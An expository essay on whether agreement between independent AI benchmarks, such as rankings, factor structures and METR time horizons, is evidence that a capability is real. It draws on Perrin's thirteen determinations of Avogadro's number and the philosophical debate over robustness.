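# Agreement between independent measurements as evidence that an AI capability is real

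## What is being measured, and what agreement between measurements means

AI evaluation means giving AI systems tasks and scoring the results. Developers, governments and forecasters treat the scores as evidence of capabilities, such as writing software or answering chemistry questions. Nobody can observe a capability directly, but people can measure it in several unrelated ways and check whether the results agree. The physicist Jean Perrin used this kind of agreement in the early twentieth century to argue that molecules exist. Whether the same argument works for AI depends on what the tests measure and what it would mean for two of them to agree.

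Suppose two teams test the same AI system. One gives it 100 bugs to fix in open-source software, the other gives it 100 chemistry questions, and both report 70%. What have they learned?

Each team has learned how the system did on that team's tasks. They can learn almost nothing from the match between the two 70% scores, because it depends on which tasks they happened to pick. If the chemistry team had left out 20 easy questions that the system got right, it would have reported 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, for the same system. The comparison only becomes informative if the teams test several systems and see whether the same ones do well on both sets, or find a way to express both results in a common unit.

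### The parts of a measurement

A task suite, usually called a benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) points out that every evaluation has an underlying table, with one row for each system, one column for each task, and a record in each cell of how that system did on that task. A score summarizes a row as one number, usually the share of tasks solved. A ranking keeps only the order of the scores.

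The scoring rule can greatly change a system's score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a system that succeeds on 75% of its attempts. Its expected score is about 42% if it must succeed on all three attempts, and about 98% if one success in three attempts is enough.

The rows of the table also need care. A language model by itself only produces text, so to fix a bug it needs software that lets it open files and run programs. The harness is that software together with the rules of the test, including which tools the system has and how many tokens (small chunks of text) it may use. Anthropic notes that a test of an "agent" tests the model and the harness together, and Truong and Koyejo add that the ability estimated for a model therefore partly reflects its harness.

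The measurement method is the whole procedure that produces the number: the tasks, scoring, harness and any statistical model applied afterwards. Two teams can differ on all of these. Consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from NIST, the US standards institute, about its draft guidance.

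### Comparing two rankings

Rank correlation measures how closely two suites agree on the order of the same systems. The usual version is Spearman's coefficient, written ρ. The example below uses five invented systems and two invented suites.

| System | Score on X | Rank on X | Score on Y | Rank on Y | Rank difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 1 | 35 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 74 | 2 | 38 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
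| C | 62 | 3 | 22 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 55 | 4 | 12 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 40 | 5 | 15 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. With n systems and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

which here gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give something near 0.

With only five systems, a ρ of 0.8 is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds. Five systems can be ranked in 120 different orders, and 8 of those match the order on suite X at least this well, so chance alone would produce 0.8 or more about one time in fifteen. The coefficient also ignores the size of the scores. Suite Y is much harder than suite X, but that doesn't affect ρ as long as the rankings stay the same. The coefficient also depends heavily on which systems are compared. Almost any two suites will rank OpenAI's GPT-2, from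 2019, below its o3, from 2025. A list full of such lopsided pairs will show a high ρ even if the suites disagree about every pair of close rivals.

### From task results to ability

A raw score mixes up how good the system is with how hard the tasks are. Item response models, which come from educational testing, try to separate the two. The simplest is the Rasch model, which Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, bring over to AI. If p is the chance that a given system solves a given task, then

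log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The left side is the log-odds of success. Each system has one ability value and each task has one difficulty value, and a computer searches for the values that best fit the table of results. When ability equals difficulty, the log-odds are zero and the system has a 50% chance of success. That chance rises to 73% if ability is one point higher and 88% if it is two points higher, and falls to 27% if it is one point lower.

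The equation uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary. If two teams fit the model separately, to different systems on different tasks, and both report an ability of 1.3, the match means no more than the two 70s did. To compare their results, the teams need something outside the tests to fix the scale.

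### Time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, pins the scale to human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, paid skilled professionals to do software and research tasks against the clock, and used the typical time of the successful attempts as the length of each task. They then assumed that the difficulty of a task for an AI system rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its length. Write t for the length in minutes and β for the steepness of the line, put β × log₂(t) in place of difficulty, and the item response model becomes

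log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − β × log₂(t)

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is one half. The log-odds are then zero, so log₂(t) = ability/β, and the horizon is 2 to the power ability/β. Suppose a fit gives some invented system an ability of 3.6 and a β of 0.6. The fitted curve looks like this:

| Length of task for a human | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2.4 | 92% |
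| 16 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | −1.2 | 23% |

The 50% horizon is 64 minutes. The same curve crosses 80% at about 13 minutes, which is five times shorter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the revised version of the METR paper, reports a similar gap for real systems, whose 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of about 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1.

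The horizon doubles each time ability rises by β, so a steady rise in ability produces exponential growth in the horizon. People usually quote the doubling time, which is the calendar time it takes for the best horizon to double.

A two-hour horizon means that a system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take humans two hours. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the system can work alone. The success rate is an average, and individual tasks can have very different rates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% therefore mostly reflects the mix of tasks, and a different mix could change it. METR also warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable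 with its current suite.

The straight-line assumption can also be wrong. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refits METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve. The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI systems. By this fit, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten.

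### Latent factors

Ability in the Rasch model is a latent variable, something nobody observes and everybody infers. A latent factor is the same idea applied to whole suites. If systems that do well on a coding suite also tend to do well in law, history and chemistry, perhaps a single unobserved quantity lies behind all four results. In symbols, for one system on one suite,

score = loading × factor + remainder

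A system has the same factor value on every suite, and a suite's loading is how strongly its scores depend on that factor. The remainder is the part of a score specific to that system on that suite. If the scores and the factor are standardized and the remainders are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two suites is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would give a correlation of 0.72. Factor analysis works in the other direction, using the observed correlations to find loadings that would reproduce them. When all the suites in a collection load on one factor, psychologists call it a general factor.

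Factor analysis uses only the correlations between test suites, so it cannot show what caused them. Suites that correlate because they all use multiple-choice questions will yield a factor just as readily as suites that draw on a common ability.

### Four kinds of agreement

The weakest kind of agreement is when two suites rank the systems in the same order. Agreement is stronger when two collections of suites with no tests in common have the same factor structure, meaning that they yield the same number of factors, with similar sorts of tests loading on each. This is less likely to arise by chance because it involves the whole pattern of correlations rather than a single one. Agreement on the rate of growth, such as equal doubling times on two suites, is stronger still. The strongest kind is agreement on the same value in the same unit, as when two unrelated suites both give a system a horizon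 of 40 minutes.

The ladder isn't perfectly strict, because a factor structure contains no dates and so implies nothing about growth either way. Arithmetic shows how the other three differ in strength. Multiplying every horizon on one suite by ten leaves the order and the doubling time unchanged but makes the values badly wrong. Squaring every horizon instead preserves the order but halves the doubling time.

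Two sets of tasks can rank models almost identically and still give very different values. Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons for six models on METR's tasks and on SWE-bench Verified, a suite of real bug reports from open-source projects. The rankings differ only in the order of GPT-4o and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose horizons on SWE-bench Verified are a few seconds apart, and the rank correlation (ρ) is 0.94. But Claude 3 Opus has a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, a nearly eightfold difference, while o1 has 39 minutes on the first and 51 minutes on the second. The growth rates also differ. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports a doubling time for 2024 models of 143 days on METR's tasks and around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. METR's researchers attribute much of the gap to the estimates of how long humans take,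 since the SWE-bench annotators seem to have underestimated the time an outsider needs to fix the easiest bugs.

Measurements can also agree on growth rates when they disagree on values, and METR's researchers expect this to be common. If a suite contains tasks that are unusually hard for their length, every system's measured horizon will be too short by a similar factor, and the slope of the trend doesn't change. For that reason, they have more confidence in the trend than in any particular model's horizon.

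Agreement of any kind counts for more when the methods are independent, meaning that what could make one go wrong would not make the other go wrong in the same way. Philosophers of science call a result that independent methods agree on "robust". When the result is the value of a quantity, "multiple determination" is a less ambiguous name. Machine-learning researchers mostly use "robustness" to mean a system's ability to answer equally well when someone rewords the question or otherwise disturbs the input. Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on reworded versions of eight kinds of task. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task, the original wording gave a systematically higher or lower score than the rewordings, by up to 15 percentage points. This shows how a system reacts to changes in one test, but not whether unrelated tests would agree.

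### What "real" might mean

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord remarked that the clear trend line in METR's results suggests its measure "is measuring something real". He was arguing from a smooth trend, but people draw the same conclusion from agreement between suites. "Real" can mean at least three things.

The most demanding view is that something in the system causes the scores. Jo and Wilson describe item response theory this way, with ability affecting the chance of a correct answer. If this view is right, a change in the ability should change results on every test that depends on it, including tests nobody has written yet.

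On a weaker standard, a quantity might count as real if it comes out the same on a second measurement and predicts results on new tasks, whatever its cause. A credit score, for example, predicts missed payments without causing them. Nguyen and Fithian tested their models' predictions by fitting the models on four fifths of METR's task families and forecasting success on the remaining fifth. They also found that the abilities from one of their models, once rescaled, were almost identical to the horizons from the standard straight-line fit. They suggest that the METR chart may be a good record of ability even if minutes of human work are the wrong unit for it.

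The least demanding sense is a useful summary. A consumer price index is useful even though it doesn't cause the price of bread. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds by using an item response model to merge many benchmarks, can also be useful whether or not anything inside the AI systems corresponds to it.

Matching rankings largely justify summarizing the results together, but they give much weaker support to the causal claim that a shared skill produces those results. A bigger training budget could improve a system's chemistry and its programming through separate skills, and the rankings on the chemistry and programming suites would still match.

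## Perrin's argument that agreement shows a quantity is real

In the years after 1908, Perrin, who taught physical chemistry at the Sorbonne, gathered thirteen ways to calculate how many molecules a fixed amount of a substance contains, some his own and some from other laboratories. The highest answer was 25% above the lowest. This is the strongest kind of agreement, on the same value in the same unit, and most physicists took it as settling whether molecules exist.

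### What was in dispute

Chemists around 1900 routinely used the idea of atoms. Elements combine in fixed proportions by weight, which makes sense if each element consists of atoms of a fixed weight. But this explanation needs only relative weights, such as an oxygen atom weighing about sixteen times as much as a hydrogen atom. It works however small the atoms are, so a sceptic could treat them as a device for remembering proportions. Thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, did not use atoms at all. Perrin (1916) conceded in *Atoms* that the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald could justly call it free of hypotheses, since its laws relate only observable quantities.

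Avogadro's number (N) is the number of molecules in one mole of a substance. A mole of oxygen weighs 32 grams, so dividing 32 grams by N gives the mass of one oxygen molecule. Chemists could therefore use N to convert relative molecular weights into absolute ones. If matter were continuous, there would be no such number. Physicists already had an estimate of about 6 × 10²³ from the behaviour of gases, but it relied on simplifications such as treating molecules as spheres. Perrin (1909), in *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire*, put the estimate's uncertainty at perhaps 40%.

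### Weighing a molecule against a grain of resin

Microscopic grains in water jitter constantly. This is called Brownian motion, after the botanist Robert Brown, who described it in 1827. Louis-Georges Gouy later ruled out the obvious causes by showing that the motion continued at night in a country cellar and did not change when he cut the light a thousandfold. The remaining explanation was that molecules of the liquid hit each grain from all sides, and the grain is so small that the blows don't quite cancel.

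Perrin saw that he could test this with a column of grains. If molecules drive the grains, a grain might behave like one very heavy molecule, and the column should thin out with height as the atmosphere does. Air thins to half its density about every 6 kilometres, and grains should do so over a far shorter distance because they are far heavier than air molecules.

The formula comes from balancing two forces on a thin horizontal layer of the liquid. Let the layer have thickness dh and hold n grains per unit of volume. Each grain has volume V, and its density exceeds that of water by Δρ, so gravity pulls the grains in the layer down with a force of n V Δρ g dh per unit of area. Their jittering pushes back. If each grain exerts as much pressure as a gas molecule would, the pressure is nRT/N, where R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. The layer is in balance when

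(RT/N) dn = −n V Δρ g dh

Adding up the layers between a lower level with concentration n₁ and a level h higher with concentration n₂ gives

N = RT ln(n₁/n₂) / (V Δρ g h)

Perrin could measure everything on the right-hand side of the formula. He apparently didn't know that Einstein had already derived a similar one, according to The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein.

For grains he used gamboge, a yellow resin that forms tiny spheres in water, and sorted them by size in a centrifuge. In his most careful attempt, several months of work turned a kilogram of gamboge into a few tenths of a gram of grains of the size he wanted. To count them he looked through a pinhole that showed no more than five or six at a time, and let the light in at regular intervals. One series of 13,000 grains gave these relative concentrations:

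| Level | Measured | Steady proportional decrease |
|---|---|---|
| 5 µm | 100 | 100 |
| 35 µm | 47 | 48 |
| 65 µm | 22.6 | 23 |
| 95 µm | 12 | 11.1 |

The concentration roughly halves every 30 µm, as the theory requires. Perrin gives a radius of 0.212 µm for these grains, hence a volume of 3.99 × 10⁻²⁰ m³, and an excess density of 206.7 kg/m³ at 20 °C. The top and bottom levels are 90 µm apart and ln(100/12) is 2.12. The calculation is then

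N = (8.314 × 293 × 2.12) / (3.99 × 10⁻²⁰ × 206.7 × 9.81 × 90 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 7.1 × 10²³

Perrin's own figure for the series was 7.05 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.022 × 10²³, so he was about 17% too high.

A rougher calculation shows why this amounts to weighing a molecule. Air thins by half over a height of 6 km, and the grains thin by half over 30 µm. The second distance is 200 million times shorter, so a grain in water must weigh about 200 million times as much as a molecule of air. The grain's effective mass is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ grams. An air molecule therefore has a mass of about 4 × 10⁻²³ grams, and a mole of air, 29 grams, contains about 7 × 10²³ molecules.

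The radius is the weak point because the formula uses its cube, so an error of only 5% would account for the whole 17%. Perrin first calculated the radius from how fast a cloud of grains sank, using Stokes's law for the friction on a sphere moving through a liquid. Jacques Duclaux objected that a law for smoothly sinking spheres might not hold for grains that dart about in all directions. Perrin answered by counting about 11,000 grains in samples of known concentration, which gave a radius of 0.212 µm, compared with 0.213 µm from Stokes's law. Some error evidently remained after these checks. The result also depends on which levels are used, and the counts at 5 and 65 µm alone give 7.5 × 10²³.

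Perrin and his co-workers then varied nearly every condition they could. They used grains whose volumes differed by a factor of 50, replaced gamboge with another resin, mastic, and ran the experiment at temperatures from −9 °C to 60 °C. They also used glycerine, which is denser than the grains, and the grains gathered at the top, as the formula predicts. N stayed between 6.5 and 7.2 × 10²³ throughout. Perrin pointed out that the formula would have given a value near zero if the grains had hardly thinned out with height, and infinity if they had all sunk to the floor.

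### Other routes to the same number

The same grains offered a second way to reach N. Einstein had worked out in 1905 how far a jittering grain should drift. If x² is the average squared displacement along one direction in time t, a is the grain's radius and ζ is the viscosity of the liquid, then

x² = RT t / (3π N a ζ)

If N is larger, the molecules are smaller and their blows are more even, so the grain drifts less. Chaudesaigues, a student in Perrin's laboratory, marked the positions of grains every 30 seconds. In his first series, x² was 50.2 µm² after 30 seconds in water at 17 °C, which gives an N of 6.6 × 10²³. Measurements over longer intervals in that series gave values from 5.9 to 8.9 × 10²³, with an average of 7.3 × 10²³. A second series averaged 6.8 × 10²³.

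These grains were again the ones with a radius of 0.212 µm, so the two methods aren't fully independent. But they use the radius differently. A radius 5% too small would make the thinning result about 17% too high and the displacement result only about 5% too high.

In an earlier experiment, Victor Henri filmed grains of rubber latex and found displacements almost three times what Einstein's formula predicted, which would make N almost nine times too small. Perrin recalled that the French physicists who followed the question decided at once that Einstein's theory was incomplete or wrong. He never found out what had misled Henri, but he had a reason to trust his own measurements more, since he knew the size of his grains and Henri had only estimated the size of his from their images. Perrin's tables leave out Henri's result, so they show slightly more agreement than the full record does.

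Radioactivity gave an estimate of N that did not depend on grains or viscosity. Radium gives off alpha particles, which are charged helium atoms. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger counted them one at a time by the jerks they produced in an electrometer, and counting flashes on a screen gave the same total. A gram of radium, leaving aside its decay products, emits 34 billion alpha particles a second, or about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ a year. A year's particles form 39 cubic millimetres of helium. A mole of gas fills 22,400 cubic centimetres, about 574,000 times as much, so a mole contains 574,000 × 1.07 × 10¹⁸ atoms, or 6.2 × 10²³.

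In 1909 the helium estimate of Avogadro's number had seemed to match Perrin's even better. James Dewar's earlier measurement of the gas gave 7.1 × 10²³, almost exactly Perrin's 7.05 × 10²³, and Perrin called agreement of this sort extraordinary. Better measurements then lowered the helium estimate to 6.2 × 10²³. The closeness of the first match was luck, though the two methods still agreed to within about 15%.

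The blue of the sky also depends on N. Air molecules scatter sunlight, and for a given refractive index (a measure of how much the air bends light), fewer and larger molecules scatter more of it. Comparing the brightness of the sky with that of the sun therefore gives an estimate of N. In 1909 this estimate was very loose, between 3 and 15 × 10²³. It was still useful because nobody could have known beforehand that estimates from the sky and from a drop of resin in water would agree even to within a factor of three.

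The final table in Perrin's book has thirteen values:

| Phenomenon | Number of values | N, in units of 10²³ |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 1 | 6.2 |
| Brownian motion of grains | 4 | 6.5 to 6.9 |
| Scattering of light by uneven distribution of molecules | 2 | 6.0 to 7.5 |
| Radiation from hot bodies | 1 | 6.4 |
| Charged particles in a gas | 1 | 6.8 |
| Radioactivity | 4 | 6.0 to 7.1 |

Perrin's thirteen values average 6.6, and eleven of them are above the modern value. If the methods had erred independently, and each had been equally likely to err high or low, eleven or more high results would occur only about one time in ninety. The four Brownian values are all high and came from grains prepared and sized the same way, so the errors were probably not entirely independent. The agreement was much better evidence that the quantity was real than that its second digit was correct.

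### From agreement to existence

Perrin concluded that the agreement gave the existence of molecules "a probability bordering on certainty". Philosophers have disagreed ever since about what kind of inference this was. Castellani (2024), in *Convergence strategies for theory assessment*, separates two questions: whether agreement shows that Perrin and the others measured N correctly, and whether it also supports the theory they used to calculate N, that matter consists of molecules.

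Wesley Salmon answered in 1984 that Perrin had argued to a common cause. Suppose two houses in a street lose power at the same minute. Neither house cut off the other's power, and two separate faults at the same moment would be a strange coincidence, so the likely cause is a fault in the line that supplies both. Radium and resin don't affect each other either, yet experiments on them give the same N. Salmon explained this agreement by saying that both consist of particles that come in the same number per mole.

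The comparison isn't exact, because a single event, the broken line, cuts off both houses. The molecules in Perrin's water were physically separate from Rutherford's radium, and the experiments share a kind of thing that has the same properties everywhere.

Nancy Cartwright gave agreement a smaller role. She doesn't accept that a theory is probably true because it would explain the facts well, but she does accept inferences from a particular effect to its most probable cause. On her account, each of Perrin's experiments already pointed to molecules, provided that his model of the experiment was right. Some of the models might have been wrong and the results artefacts, meaning products of the method itself. But thirteen artefacts would be very unlikely to agree on a number, so the agreement removed that worry. This reading is more cautious than Salmon's, and it also requires a causal account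 of how each experiment works, because without one there is no inference to molecules for the agreement to support.

Ian Hacking's version of the argument needs less theory. His example was small dense bodies in blood platelets, which show up under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The two instruments rely on unrelated physical processes, so it would be absurd to think that both had produced the same pattern of dots by mistake. A biologist can conclude that the dots are real without knowing what they are. The argument therefore establishes that something is there, but very little about its nature.

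William Wimsatt turned the idea into a general rule. Castellani reports that he applied robustness to objects, properties and theorems as well as measured values, and held that it distinguishes what is trustworthy from what is fleeting. Separate lines of evidence make a conclusion safer because they are unlikely to all mislead at once. If three methods each have a 10% chance of misleading, and their failures are unrelated, all three will mislead only one time in a thousand. A single argument gets weaker as steps are added, so one with three steps, each 90% reliable, holds up only 73% of the time.

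### How much the agreement is worth

Bayes' rule turns the argument into arithmetic:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the agreement if N exists) / (chance of the agreement if it doesn't)

Suppose a reader in 1900 gives molecules a 10% chance of existing, which is odds of 1 to 9. Four methods each produce a value for N, which could fall in any of ten bands, each covering a factor of ten. Each of the last three methods has an 80% chance of landing in the same band as the first if molecules exist, and a 10% chance if they don't. The chance that all four agree is then 0.8³ = 0.512 if molecules exist and 0.1³ = 0.001 if they don't. Agreement therefore multiplies the reader's odds by 512, which raises the probability that molecules exist from 10% to about 98%.

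Now add some chance that a shared mistake would push all four methods into the same band whether or not N exists.

| Chance of a shared mistake | Agreement if N exists | Agreement if it doesn't | Odds multiplied by | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.512 | 0.001 | 512 | 98% |
| 1% | 0.517 | 0.011 | 47 | 84% |
| 5% | 0.536 | 0.051 | 10.5 | 54% |
| 20% | 0.610 | 0.201 | 3 | 25% |

A 5% chance of a shared mistake is enough to lower the reader's confidence from near certainty to even odds. Adding more methods with the same weakness can't fix this, because their agreement can never multiply the odds by more than 20. This is why the radium measurements added much more to Perrin's case than a fifth experiment with gamboge grains would have.

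The result also depends on what the sceptic believes. The calculation above compares two explanations of the agreement, that molecules exist and that it is a coincidence. A more careful sceptic might say that nature behaves exactly as if there were molecules, whether or not there are any. That sceptic expects the agreement just as much as Perrin did, so it doesn't change the odds between their two views.

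Perrin showed how a sceptic could accept the agreement without mentioning molecules. Setting two formulas for N equal to each other removes N and leaves a relation between things that anyone can measure. In Perrin's example, the brightness of the yellow light from a furnace of molten iron predicts how fast tiny spheres spread through water. Thirteen formulas give twelve such relations, and a sceptic can accept them all. Perrin replied that nobody could have found these relations without the molecular theory, and that dropping it afterwards would be like cutting the roots of a plant that is still growing. That is a good reason to keep using the theory, and I think it is also some evidence for it, but it isn't a proof. Bas van Fraassen and Robert Hudson, among others, interpret Perrin's achievement differently.

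### What made the case strong

Four features gave the agreement its force.

1. A theory predicted each result. For every method, physicists had an equation, derived from the assumption that molecules exist, that stated which measurements fix N and how. Without those equations, the volume of helium from radium and the thinning of resin grains would have had no bearing on each other.

2. Every method gave a value in the same unit, molecules per mole. Nobody could stretch or shift one scale to make it fit another, as people can with test scores.

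3. The methods had different sources of error. A wrong radius would spoil the results from the grains but leave the count of alpha particles untouched. Where methods did share an input, as the Brownian ones did, their agreement was worth less.

4. The results had plenty of room to disagree. Before the experiments, the thinning of the grains could have implied almost any value of N from zero to infinity, so landing within 25% of one another was a test that the methods could easily have failed.

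## The case that agreement shows less than it seems to

Philosophers who criticize the argument from agreement question how much the agreement between Perrin's methods added to the case for molecules. Most of them accept his measurements, and several believe in molecules.

### Measuring a quantity and showing that a thing exists

Van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, argues that Perrin solved a different problem from the one philosophers credit him with solving. A theory is useful to experimenters only if they can determine its quantities by measurement and different ways of measuring the same quantity give the same value. Van Fraassen takes both requirements from the mathematician Hermann Weyl and calls a theory that meets them empirically grounded.

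Measurements of this kind depend on the theory itself. Suppose two weights hang from the ends of a string that runs over a pulley, and the heavier one accelerates downward at a fifth of the rate of free fall. By Newton's laws, that fraction equals (M − m)/(M + m), so the heavier weight has 1.5 times the mass of the lighter. Someone who rejects Newton's laws can watch the same weights and deny that anyone has measured a mass. Similarly, counting Perrin's grains gives Avogadro's number only if a visible grain behaves like a very large molecule, an assumption Perrin himself introduced as a plausible hypothesis.

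Van Fraassen argues that this isn't circular, provided that the same measurements could have refuted the theory. He adapts this condition from the philosopher Clark Glymour and illustrates it with the gas law, PV = RT. If one reading has a pressure of 2, a volume of 3 and a temperature of 30, then R = 0.2. For a second reading with a pressure of 3 and a volume of 1, the law then requires a temperature of 15. If the thermometer read 11 instead, no value of R would fit both readings.

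The kinetic theory, which treats heat as the motion of molecules, had failed such tests. If molecules are smooth, hard spheres, it predicts that a gas needs 1.67 times as much heat to warm up at constant pressure as at constant volume. Experiments gave 1.4, and James Clerk Maxwell said in 1860 that the discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis". Perrin's agreement was therefore a real success. Van Fraassen sees it as completing a long effort to make the theory measurable, and as a good reason for physicists to keep building atomic models. But he finds it "rather a strange reading" to treat it as proof that molecules exist, partly because Perrin's equations still treated them as hard elastic spheres.

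In *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*, Chen and Hricko report Alan Chalmers's answer to the point about spheres. Chalmers agrees that the kinetic theory was strictly false, but he wants to test its claims one at a time. He argues that many of them must have been roughly right, because otherwise it would be a remarkable coincidence for such varied evidence to fit the theory's predictions.

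Stathis Psillos puts the coincidence into a Bayesian form. Let p be the probability of atoms before the experiments. Let f be the chance of getting Perrin's value if there are no atoms, divided by the chance of getting it if there are. Then

probability afterwards = p / (p + f × (1 − p))

If f is 0.01, a reader who starts out 10% confident ends up about 92% confident, but one who starts at 0.1% reaches only 9%. The agreement therefore isn't enough by itself, and Psillos says that Perrin had already made atoms a serious possibility by ruling out other causes of Brownian motion. This argument is strong against anyone who would attribute the agreement to luck. It has no force against a sceptic who says only that nature behaves as if there were atoms, because for that sceptic f is 1.

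Chen and Hricko defend a smaller conclusion, that Perrin had good reason to believe in separate particles, whatever else they are like. He found how many particles a mole contains, they argue, and only separate things can be counted. But methods can also agree on a constant that isn't a count of anything. James Joule found that a given amount of work produces about the same amount of heat whether it drives a paddle wheel, an electric generator or an air pump, and nobody infers from this that heat is made of particles. The case for separate particles therefore depends heavily on experiments such as Rutherford and Geiger's, which registered alpha particles one by one.

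Smith and Seth (2020), in *Brownian Motion and Molecular Reality*, treat Perrin's experiments as model cases of using a theory to get values for something that can't be measured directly. According to Castellani, they infer from the matching magnitudes that the methods were measuring the same quantity, rather than arguing that a coincidence would be unlikely. This inference is more modest than Chalmers's, since two methods can measure the same quantity even if the theory is wrong about much else. Miyake and Smith (2023), in *Realism, physical meaningfulness, and molecular spectroscopy*, think the dispute over realism is easier to resolve with evidence from after the late 1920s, when stable measurements of molecular properties first became possible.

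### One good method instead of many

Robert Hudson argues in *Seeing Things* (2014) that scientists seldom reason from agreement. He says they instead look for the most reliable method available and trust it. If they can't tell which of several methods to trust, they look for separate evidence about the methods.

In later work Hudson applied this to Perrin. He argues that Perrin trusted the column-of-grains method and used its result to check Einstein's formulas. Perrin's 1926 Nobel lecture, which Chen and Hricko quote, gives this account some support. Perrin said he wanted to see whether the formulas led to "the value already found". Hudson calls this calibration. It is like testing a new scale with a one-kilogram weight. A reading of one kilogram is a reason to trust the scale, but it doesn't change anyone's opinion of the weight. Hudson does believe in atoms. He thinks calibration confirmed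 a series of additions to the atomic picture, while the theory that matter is continuous had no such successes.

In biology, several methods once agreed on something that wasn't there. Electron microscopes showed structures called mesosomes inside bacteria, even when the samples were prepared in different ways. Biologists now think that the preparation produced them, though philosophers still argue about how to interpret the episode.

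Hudson writes that once scientists have their best method, they can ignore the others. Jacob Stegenga, who has his own doubts about agreement, reviewed Hudson's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews and found this approach worse than relying on agreement. He imagines a small randomized trial in which a drug lowers the risk of death by 2%, and ten large but less reliable studies in which it raises the risk by 1%. A doctor who read only the trial would miss the evidence of harm from the other ten studies.

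Perrin's results are also a reason not to rely on one method. His careful series with the grains gave a value 17% too high, while the improved helium measurement was only 3% too high. Anyone who had calibrated other methods against the grains would have wrongly concluded that the helium measurement was the less accurate one.

Hudson also disputes the mathematical argument for using a second method. Elliott Sober had shown that two independent witnesses who agree are better evidence than one. Hudson replied that by the same reasoning, hearing one witness twice should help just as much. Stegenga points out the mistake. If each witness is right 80% of the time, the first report multiplies the odds that it is true by 4, and a matching report from an independent witness raises that factor to 16. But the first witness is certain to repeat the same report whether or not it is true, so hearing it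 again leaves the factor at 4.

Hudson mostly treats agreement as a reason to trust the methods. Stegenga answers that agreement can raise confidence in the result, the methods, or sometimes both, and that most scientists and philosophers use it to support the result. They could still use it that way even if Hudson were right about the methods.

### When the methods disagree

Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, accepts that Perrin's argument was convincing but doubts that it is typical. Historians and philosophers tend to write about successes, and in most research the methods conflict. Sometimes one experiment gives evidence for a claim and another gives evidence against it. In other cases the results are too different in kind to compare without further assumptions. For instance, a result in mice and a doctor's experience with patients aren't measured in a common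 unit.

His example is how influenza spreads. Clinicians mostly thought it needed close contact, because outbreaks rarely spread over long distances and hospital staff seldom caught it except from patients they had cared for closely. Some virologists and occupational health experts thought it could travel through the air. Their evidence was mathematical models, some of the animal experiments, and a case in which one passenger infected many others on a grounded aeroplane.

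The answer affected which masks hospitals should buy, since airborne spread would call for expensive ones fitted to each face. In 2007 the UK Department of Health decided that the "balance of evidence" favoured spread by droplets and contact, but didn't explain how it had weighed the evidence. Stegenga concludes that the advice to use several methods is "worse than useless" in such a case, because having several methods caused the problem.

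The best reply is that disagreement gives researchers something to investigate. In the 1820s and 1830s the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of mercury and sulphur vapour, expecting atomic weights that fitted the rest of chemistry. They didn't fit, and by 1836 he wanted to remove the word "atom" from science. Chemists later traced the conflict to the assumption that molecules of every gaseous element contain the same number of atoms. Mercury vapour consists of single atoms, while a molecule of sulphur vapour contains several. Neither method had shown this by itself, and correcting the assumption removed the conflict.

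That reply works for people who can wait. Chemists took decades to sort out the vapour densities, but a health department in a pandemic has to choose masks at once. Treating agreement as the goal is also risky, because researchers who search hard for errors while their results conflict, and stop as soon as the results match, will produce some agreement just by choosing when to stop.

### What makes two methods independent

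Hudson's most fundamental objection is that independence "lacks clarity". On a natural definition, two methods are independent if, once you know whether the hypothesis is true, learning the result of one doesn't change the probability of any result from the other. But this is hard to check. Perrin had only one Avogadro's number to measure, so he couldn't see how often two of his methods went wrong together. We also can't require methods to share nothing, since even the methods based on the column of grains and the blue of the sky rely on some of the same physics.

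Methods may also be linked by how they were developed. Stegenga cites William Bechtel's observation that scientists often calibrate a new technique against an old one. If biologists adjust a new microscope technique until it reproduces the old technique's images, later agreement between the two partly reflects those adjustments.

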